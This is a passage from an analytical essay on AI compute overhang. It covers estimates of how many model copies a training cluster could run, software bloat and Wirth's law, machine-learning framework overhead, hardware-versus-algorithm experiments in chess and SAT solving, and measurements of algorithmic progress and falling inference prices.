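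Another argument for a sudden jump requires no breakthrough and no extra hardware. Training a large AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies. This weakens part of Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion. They expected an AI built at the limit of affordable hardware to leave little room for extra copies, but that holds only if running the AI, rather than training it, takes up the hardware.

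Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumed that a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Amodei expects the resources used to train a powerful AI to be enough to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

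Anyone can check the order of magnitude with the standard approximations for language models. Let N be the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N. The full training run therefore costs about 6ND operations, while generating one token costs about 2N. In the time that training took, the same cluster can generate

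6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. The result is the same for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, if N is the number in use.

If D = 30 trillion tokens and the training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can generate 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 10 million a second. That is enough to run about a million copies at 10 tokens a second each.

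A million copies running for 100 days is about 280,000 copy-years, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Most of the difference comes from the amount of training data. If each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's assumptions imply a model with 5 trillion parameters and about 33,000 trillion training tokens, some 1,100 times as many tokens as in this example. Estimates of the number of copies depend heavily on how much more training developers will do per parameter.

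Most other estimates are in the millions. *Counting AGIs* quotes estimates of 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6 from the researcher Tom Davidson, and of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents from the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, they would need to generate 500 million words a second, at least 50 times the output of the whole cluster in the example. The forecast assumes that major gains in algorithmic efficiency come first.

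A copy of a model is not always equivalent to a worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. Its estimate is about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI can already do. A job with one step that the model can't do may still need a person, however many copies are available.

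The gradualist objection applies to copies too. The previous model also ran in large numbers, so replacing it with a slightly better one need not cause a jump. The change would be sudden if the new model was the first that could do some important job from start to finish, since its developer could then assign a very large number of copies to that job within days. However, running them would take up computing power on the cluster that the developer also wants to use to train the next model.

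### What reasoning and memory do to the count

Each of the million copies in the example produces 10 tokens a second, all counted as useful output. If each useful token instead takes 100 tokens of reasoning and checking, only 100,000 of the cluster's 10 million tokens a second are useful, enough for about 10,000 copies at the same useful speed. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* raises this problem for Karnofsky's estimate by considering the possibility that the first human-level systems will cost as much to run as the most expensive setting of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

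The calculation also assumes equal hardware utilisation, meaning that chips reach the same share of their rated speed when generating text as when training. The share is usually lower during generation. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can load part of the model from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In generation, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must read the model's parameters again at every step. Chips calculate much faster than they read from memory, so they spend part of the time waiting for data.

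Grouping requests reduces the waste, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each request. For example, a chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 3 trillion bytes a second, with two bytes per parameter. Each request needs two operations per parameter, so the chip needs about 330 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. With 33, it can reach at most a tenth of its rated speed. Long reasoning makes large groups harder to assemble, because the chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each conversation. To allow for such differences, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models the time to process a prompt separately from the time to generate the answer.

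The two corrections multiply. The table shows how many copies the example gives if generation reaches the same utilisation as training, and if it reaches only a fifth of that utilisation.

| Tokens generated per useful token | Equal utilisation | One fifth of training's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Even these figures leave out the tokens an agent reads, which also take computing power unless the provider has stored the results of an earlier pass. But lower-precision arithmetic or better serving software would raise the count.

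Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects that rapid growth in the compute spent on serving customers would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, also predicts that fewer copies of the first human-level systems will run at once and that each will cost more. The effect depends on where developers spend the extra inference. They can also use it in training, by having a model work on a task at great length and then training on the results. If the next model learns to do the task with less reasoning, the number of copies goes back up.

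## Evidence from ordinary software and from machine-learning code

Personal computers provide some evidence about whether buyers use cheaper computing for useful work or for overhead, which economic models can't determine. Their processors became thousands of times faster while people went on using them for many of the same tasks, such as writing letters.

### Wirth's law

Niklaus Wirth, who created the programming language Pascal, made the best-known complaint that software uses up hardware gains in a 1995 article, "A Plea for Lean Software". His sentence "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster" became known as Wirth's law. A popular version is "What Intel giveth, Microsoft taketh away." Wirth credited the idea to a colleague, Martin Reiser.

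In a passage that the software engineer jmoiron quotes in a blog post, Wirth recalled that around 1970 a text editor needed about 8,000 bytes of memory. An operating system had to fit into the same amount, and a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, into 32 kilobytes. By 1995 editors needed 100 times as much, and operating systems and compilers needed megabytes. Wirth did not think the software had become any faster.

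Wirth gave two causes. Hardware improved so quickly that programmers could get away with wasteful code, and customers could not tell essential features from nice-to-have ones. His counterexample was Oberon, an operating system he and Jürg Gutknecht had built in the late 1980s. According to *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), Oberon needed only 200 kilobytes, including its editor and compiler.

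*Episode 56* of the podcast Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programmers, which discusses the article, objects that Oberon had no customers and no market to reach. Commercial developers add features because each customer uses a different subset of them, and hurry to release before their competitors. Oberon is good evidence that small software is possible, but not that a company could have made a living selling it.

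### Did software cancel out faster hardware?

Suppose the new version of a program needs G times as many operations as the old one, and new computers are H times as fast. The time for a task is then multiplied by G / H, and Wirth's law holds if G is greater than H. A program that nobody changes has G = 1 and gets the full benefit of better hardware. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, reports that scores on a standard set of test programs rose 52-fold in about a decade, almost as much as a doubling every two years by chipmakers would have given over the period he charted.

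By contrast, software that keeps changing can use up hardware gains. Larus, who worked at Microsoft, found that the minimum processor and memory the company recommended for Windows grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. G was therefore roughly equal to H for someone who always bought the cheapest suitable machine. Wirth's law requires software's demands to grow faster than hardware improves, and those of Windows did not clearly do so.

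In 2017 the engineer Dan Luu tested the law on a very simple task, displaying a typed character on the screen. He filmed computers with a high-speed camera and measured the time from when a key started to move until the character had fully appeared. The Mac Observer reprints his results, some of which are below.

| Computer | Year | Clock speed | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 |
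| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 |
| NeXT Cube | 1988 | 25 MHz | 150 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 |
| Custom PC, 165 Hz display | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 50 |
| PowerSpec G405, Linux, 60 Hz display | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 90 |
| PowerSpec G405, Windows | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 |

With Windows, the 2017 PC took nearly seven times as long as the Apple IIe to show a typed character, even though its clock ran 4,200 times as fast. That fits Wirth's law, at least for typing into a terminal window. But Luu measured whatever machines he came across, and some of the old ones were slow too.

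The delay is also a poor measure of how much work the processor does, because most of that time is spent waiting. Modern keyboards check for keypresses less often than the Apple IIe did. The keypress then passes through several programs, and the finished picture waits for the screen to refresh. A former Apple engineer who described these steps on iPhones to Luu estimated that the processor works for a few milliseconds. On the custom PC, raising the display's refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second cut the delay from 140 to 50 milliseconds with the same processor. The processor is mostly free for other work during the delay, so a long delay is poor evidence that software has absorbed the machine's compute.

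### How much speed programmers can win back

A better test is to rewrite a slow program and see how much faster it gets. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that software, algorithms and chip design would have to supply more of the performance gains as transistors stopped shrinking. Their example was matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers and makes up much of the work in a neural network. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the four-line Python calculation in C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times as fast, and full tuning made it 62,806 times as fast as the Python version.

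Tao Schardl, one of the paper's co-authors, teaches a similar exercise at MIT, with somewhat different timings. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists these steps for two tables of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
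| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| The same with compiler optimisation | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |

Standard Python interprets the program as it runs, while a C compiler translates it into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops lets the program use numbers stored next to each other, so it waits for memory less often. The last step is only a setting that makes the compiler look for faster instructions.

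The fastest version in the table reaches only 0.3 percent of the processor's peak speed, which leaves room for a further gain of up to about 330-fold. Leiserson and colleagues sped up their own version further by splitting the work among the processor's cores, using instructions that handle several numbers at once, and finally using features specific to Intel chips. On a logarithmic scale, the move from Python to C accounts for 35 percent of their 62,806-fold gain and the later tuning for 65 percent. Most of the loss came from leaving parts of the chip unused, which switching to a faster language alone would not have fixed.

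Bloat can therefore absorb a gain while leaving it available as a reserve. Schardl's Python version takes almost six hours to do a job that the same computer could do in under a minute.

Few programs can be sped up this much. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) says that Python is "completely unsuited for" this task and that the benchmark is likely to give exaggerated results. Python programmers normally multiply large matrices with a library that someone else has already tuned.

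Tuning also speeds up only the code it touches. If that code takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Even with s = 62,806, the program speeds up only tenfold if f is 90 percent, and by 11 percent if f is 10 percent. In a program whose running time is spread over thousands of routines, programmers would have to tune a great many of them to gain much.

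Programmers' time is expensive, too. At a newspaper publisher, jmoiron's team found that its page templates were sending the database hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them identical, each time they ran. The team had too many complicated templates to rewrite, so it added a layer of software to store the answers. Luu notes that engineers often fix slow systems by making them more complex.

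Compatibility is another limit. Larus writes that Microsoft rarely removed features, because it could seldom be sure that no customer used them. One person might use only 10 percent of an Office program's features, but customers together used all of them. For reasons like these, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts in its abstract that gains from better software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

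### What users got in return

jmoiron accepts Wirth's law but disagrees that users gained nothing. Windows, icons and pop-up menus, which Wirth disliked, made computers usable for many more people. Larus gives other examples. Word checks spelling and grammar while the user types. Modern screens use 32 bits for each dot where early ones used a single bit, which takes more computation but allows colour and readable fonts. Safety can be quite cheap. In Singularity, an experimental operating system, checks against two common kinds of memory error added about 4.5 percent to running time.

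Much of the benefit went to programmers. Larus wrote the same trivial program in C and in the newer language C#, and the C# version used about five times as much memory, but programming in C# is faster and less prone to error. The National Academies similarly report that companies chose slower languages because they valued correct and capable software more than speed. In the lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) called performance "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for properties such as reliability and ease of use.

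"Waste" is thus too strong a word for most of the lost speed, but it probably fits some of it. Larus describes developers who stop tuning once a program runs acceptably on a basic machine, even if it uses twice the resources it needs. When the basic machine improves, they can stop sooner. Larus found no systematic measurements of how much hardware progress went to features, easier programming or carelessness, so nobody can reliably estimate the wasted share.

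### Overhead in machine-learning frameworks

Machine-learning code has avoided some of this. Developers usually write it in Python, but they use frameworks such as PyTorch, whose core routines are written in faster languages. Most of the gain from switching from Python to C in the matrix example is therefore no longer available to them, although the frameworks add overhead of their own.

Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, studied why more efficient models and faster chips often failed to give faster answers. The graphics processor (GPU) does most of the arithmetic, but an ordinary processor has to send it each operation. If the operations are small, the GPU finishes one before the next arrives. As a simplification, the time for an answer is

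T = max(F, W / S),

where F is the time the framework needs to send all the operations, W is the amount of arithmetic and S is the GPU's speed. When F is the larger term, reducing W or raising S changes nothing.

In their measurements, BERT, a language model from 2018, took 13.6 milliseconds to process one text of 128 tokens and 13.4 milliseconds to process four together. A single text four times as long also took 13.4 milliseconds, as did a model with layers twice as wide. Funnel Transformer, a design that matches BERT's accuracy with 42 percent fewer operations, was slower than BERT because its extra layers gave the framework more to send. BERT also ran more slowly on Nvidia's A100 chip than on the older V100 when it handled one text at a time, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

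This kind of overhead takes a growing share of hardware gains even if the software gets no slower. F stays the same while each new GPU shrinks W / S, so more jobs reach the point where the GPU waits. Fernandez and colleagues found that BERT had reached that point on the 3090 but not on the older 1080 Ti.

Much of the lost capacity is easy to recover, however. Processing four texts together gives four times the output in the same time, if four requests are waiting. Compiling the model also helps, by merging many small operations into fewer large ones. Two compiled alternatives were on average 34 and 71 percent faster than ordinary PyTorch when processing one input at a time, but the choice of framework made little difference with more than 16.

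Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, looked for a different problem, code that a program includes but never runs. Their tool records which GPU routines a job calls, finds them in the framework's library files and blanks out the rest. It also removes unused CPU code. In tests on ten jobs, using four frameworks and three models, the trimmed versions gave essentially identical output.

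The tool removed 66 to 75 percent of the GPU code and reduced the total file size by 40 to 55 percent. Most of the GPU code it removed was for other GPU designs. One PyTorch library contained versions for six designs so that the same download would work on all of them.

These large cuts saved little computing. The trimmed jobs ran on average 2.6 seconds faster, almost entirely because they loaded less code at startup, and the saving hardly depended on how long the job ran. It was 45 percent of an 8-second image-recognition job but rounded to zero for an 80-minute training job. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the tool saved about 5.5 seconds, or 0.006 percent of the running time of a server that starts once and runs all day.

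Loading time matters more to a company that keeps starting new machines as demand changes. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined 15 containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs. It found that bloat made up as much as 80 percent of some containers and increased setup time by up to 370 percent.

Code that runs but contributes nothing would be a bigger reserve of compute, but it is harder to find. Zhang and Ali-Eldin found possible evidence of it in TensorFlow, Google's framework, which used far more functions than PyTorch to train the same model. Their tool can't remove such code because it keeps every function that a job calls.

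### Serving code at large AI companies

Companies that serve language models to millions of people have a much stronger reason to tune their code than Microsoft had in the 1990s, because they pay for the chips it runs on. Microsoft's customers paid for the computers that Windows slowed down. At Anthropic, a one percent saving on compute would have been worth $89 million in the first half of 2026. Larus foresaw this difference in 2008, writing that a company that runs software on its own servers benefits directly from better processors. It can serve the same customers with fewer machines or add features.

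The work is also more concentrated. A language model repeats a small set of operations for every token, so f in the tuning formula is close to 1, whereas an office program spreads its running time over many features. Engineers can therefore gain a lot by tuning a few routines, but for the same reason they have probably already made most of the easy gains.

The results from Fernandez and colleagues support the same conclusion, because large services process many requests together and framework overhead nearly disappears in large groups. The overhead could return in products that use small groups to answer very quickly. But the experiments used models far smaller than today's and did not cover models that run across several machines, where communication adds other delays.

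Even so, tuned code can still be made much more efficient. Google, which has long experience of running large data centres, cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 percent in a single year, though part of the cut came from changes to the models.

The larger reserve may be in code that runs less often. Fernandez and colleagues note that researchers mostly develop models in slower, uncompiled frameworks because these are easier to work with. In large training runs, large operations hide the framework's overhead, but in small experiments they may not. A company with thousands of small experiments could therefore have a lot of slack, though no single experiment would justify an engineer's time to remove the overhead.

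### AI coding agents and the cost of removing bloat

AI coding agents could make performance tuning worthwhile by reducing the programmer time it takes. Tuning suits them well because a test can check that the new code gives the same output and runs faster. OpenAI has already used its models to write some of its serving code.

Agents help less with compatibility. Tests cover only the uses that someone thought to include, so a rarely used feature can break unnoticed. According to *MergeShuffle* (2026), many tools for trimming libraries need the library's source code, miss code that a particular user doesn't need but others do, or fail on large libraries.

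When programming takes less work, so does adding features, which is also how software used up earlier hardware gains. And people can now ask a model to do what an ordinary program would do far more efficiently. In one case, jmoiron had a language model convert a collection of recipes from one format to another. The model converted one file every ten minutes and made mistakes. A short program did the same job at 70 files a second, or 42,000 in the time the model took for one. jmoiron also describes a man who asked his personal agent to remind him to buy milk. The agent repeatedly queried Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, to check whether it was daytime yet. Each query cost 75 cents, and the total overnight was almost $20.

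jmoiron fears that engineers may have lost the fight against bloat for this reason. Two anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, and both are much easier to fix than an old operating system. A few lines of ordinary code can replace the model in each case, and a coding agent can write them. Someone has to notice the waste first, though.

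## Experiments that separate better algorithms from faster hardware

Schardl's matrix exercise kept the computer the same and changed only the code. A few researchers have made similar comparisons across decades by running new software on old machines and old software on new ones. The first test shows what an old machine could have done all along if someone had known how to program it, so it is the most direct way to detect spare capability that nobody noticed at the time. The second shows how much performance would have improved with faster hardware alone.

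### Chess

Chess suits these tests because it has a common rating scale, Elo, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum writer hippke tested how much hardware a modern chess program would have needed to reach a given playing strength. To imitate slower processors, hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016, could examine. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against older programs and slower copies of itself, which gave a rating for each speed. Old benchmark results linked these speeds to real computers.

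At the speed of a good home computer from 1997, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 3,000. It dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second, and a 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run 70 million. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played at world-champion level three years before Deep Blue's win. hippke puts the gap at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap was smaller on the older 386 processors, which were too slow to do much with any algorithm.

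At Christiano's request, hippke tried the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Because Rebel never drew, hippke couldn't measure how much weaker it was.

A comparison of Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, worked better. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good home processors had become about eight times as fast. Eight times the compute closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on how hippke measured it, which leaves 50 to 70 percent for algorithms. The two compute gains multiply to 256, and the algorithms' share of that on a logarithmic scale is 63 percent, within the same range. hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

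Programs built around neural networks scale down to old hardware less well. Leela Chess Zero, one such program, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the compute for the same rating. Some old machines could not have run the larger networks. Even a programmer in 1994 who knew exactly how Leela worked would have struggled to find enough compute to train it.

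hippke expects future algorithms to make two to three orders of magnitude better use of today's hardware. That is a guess from one game, and from the kind of chess program that scales down best.

### Logic problems

SAT solvers are programs that look for a combination of true and false values that meets every logical condition in a list. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

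| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Each pairing solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

It is harder to divide the full improvement between the computer and the solvers. Starting from 53 solved problems, the new computer alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. The new solvers can solve many of these problems only on the new computer. The count of solved problems is a rough measure because it depends on how many problems happened to be slightly too hard to solve before.

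The gain from newer hardware also depends on the program. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

### What a replay leaves out

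These tests show that an old machine could have run a better program, but nobody in 1994 had Stockfish. Its developers improved it over many years, partly by playing new versions against old ones. By hippke's figures, a 2019 computer was about 1,400 times as fast as the 486, so test games that took the newer computer a day would have taken the 486 almost four years. Programmers in 1994 could have used many machines or played quicker games. But finding an algorithm can take far more compute than running it, and programmers couldn't use part of the old machines' spare capability until faster hardware arrived.

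Programmers have also gradually found ways to use spare capability in existing hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems, such as business scheduling. On fixed hardware, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of several hundred thousandfold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The head of a company that sells these solvers did the analysis, so he had a reason to show large gains. But if the trend is even roughly right, a 1990 computer could have solved these problems far faster with better software, which programmers took two decades to develop.

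### Estimates for neural networks

Hernandez and Brown trained a series of published image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in the field. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. The measured gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy about two thirds of the way through training, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

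The choice of accuracy target affects the estimated rate of progress even more. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), estimated that the compute needed on their test halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent.

Retraining every generation of large language models would be extremely expensive, so most estimates for them rely on statistics. In 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to hundreds of published models, relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and year of release. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year. The 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 comes from this study.

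*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out a flaw in this method: the formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. A developer with better algorithms might need less data to stay ahead, or might also be good at collecting data and so use more. In either case, the formula attributes some of the improvement to the wrong cause.

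In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could look like 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on which of these tendencies was stronger. Whitfill inferred from a comparison with controlled experiments that Ho and colleagues might have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, though other differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

### Taking a language model apart

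Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses both the algorithm and the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran a set of them for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. In a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

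No single component made much difference. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a better method of adjusting the model's parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain. Moving the step that keeps the model's internal values in a stable range gave a 1.87-fold gain. Changing how fast the model learned at each stage of training gave a gain of less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer arrived in 2017, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers will therefore probably overstate the total.

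Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss L at each level of compute C:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The value of b was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29-fold at the harder threshold of 2.5. Both thresholds are stated after subtracting the 1.9.

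The two exponents determine how fast the advantage grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). The transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

so it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a transformer with several older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those components gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

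A second improvement that depends on scale is a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. An influential 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, other researchers found that size and data should grow equally. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a large training run in 2023.

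The gains that could be accounted for total 3,360-fold when extended to 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new budget rule contribute 88 percent of that total. Steady progress over the decade could therefore have come largely from developers applying these two ideas at ever larger scales.

The extrapolation starts from small experiments. The final ones took three days on eight older chips, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the curves have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Making the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger would change the total to 485-fold or almost 36,000-fold, respectively, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. More careful tuning might also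 have helped the LSTM. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how large that advantage was in 2023.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that researchers call any gain that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic", even though much of it comes from better training data.

Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) with a design much like that of the SAT experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

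Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many changes to model design make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable or within memory limits, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

The table compares estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency.

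| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistics on published models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistics on benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Experiments at up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
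| Ho's best guess in 2026, from Epoch AI | Judgement, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. The range for Gundlach and colleagues, for example, reflects only the 25 percent change in the exponent gap. But the two experimental estimates are the lowest, and both leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks. This stage has driven much of the recent progress.

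### Gains that wait for more compute

When a gain grows with scale, a developer gets the full benefit only by spending more on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 leaves capability unchanged. Raising T to 1,000 as well brings capability to 1,000,000, whereas the same compute with the old algorithm would give 100,000.

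This reverses the usual hardware overhang, since the algorithm comes before the compute needed to benefit from it. Someone who trains only small models can't build up much of this kind of gain and may not notice that it exists. A developer who later scales up could see a large improvement without any new discovery.

Late discovery can also make the first gain larger. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. But an advantage that large would be hard to miss, so Forethought doubts that the transformer could have stayed undiscovered for long as compute grew. By the same argument, it is less likely that a very large gain of this kind remains undiscovered today, at least at scales where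 developers already run many experiments.

Past gains may have depended on scale partly because developers looked for methods that worked at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

Small models have improved a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, fell 50-fold. This probably helped lower AI prices.

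Some of that saving may depend on larger models. Developers often distil small models from larger ones that had to be trained first, and estimates of the small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

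## Price data on fixed and frontier performance

Customers pay to run models, not train them, so market prices reflect efficiency gains that training experiments don't measure. In recent years, the price of matching an older result has fallen several-fold a year, while the price of the best available result has risen about as fast.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026). Gundlach also led the experiments with LSTMs and transformers, but this study uses price lists instead of training runs.

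### Measuring the price of a result

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes what providers charge per token. Gundlach and colleagues used archived copies of its web pages to find the lowest price for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens the models used on several benchmarks. Multiplying those token counts by the price per token gives the cost of running a model on a full benchmark.

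The largest set covers GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. It has 138 price points for 93 models, because it counts a model again when its price changes. The set for OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, has 109 points. The set for SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, has only 21.

For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

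where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit makes a point near the top of the scale count for more than a point in the middle, so going from 90 to 95 percent is a bigger step than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in price among models with the same score.

The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. This leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about this test would never choose it.

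### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

The table shows how many times cheaper a fixed score became each year.

| Benchmark | On the price-performance frontier | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software figure is weak evidence of a fall because its interval includes 1, which would mean no fall. The rates for all models are lower, perhaps because many developers had aims other than a cheap score on these tests, such as quick answers.

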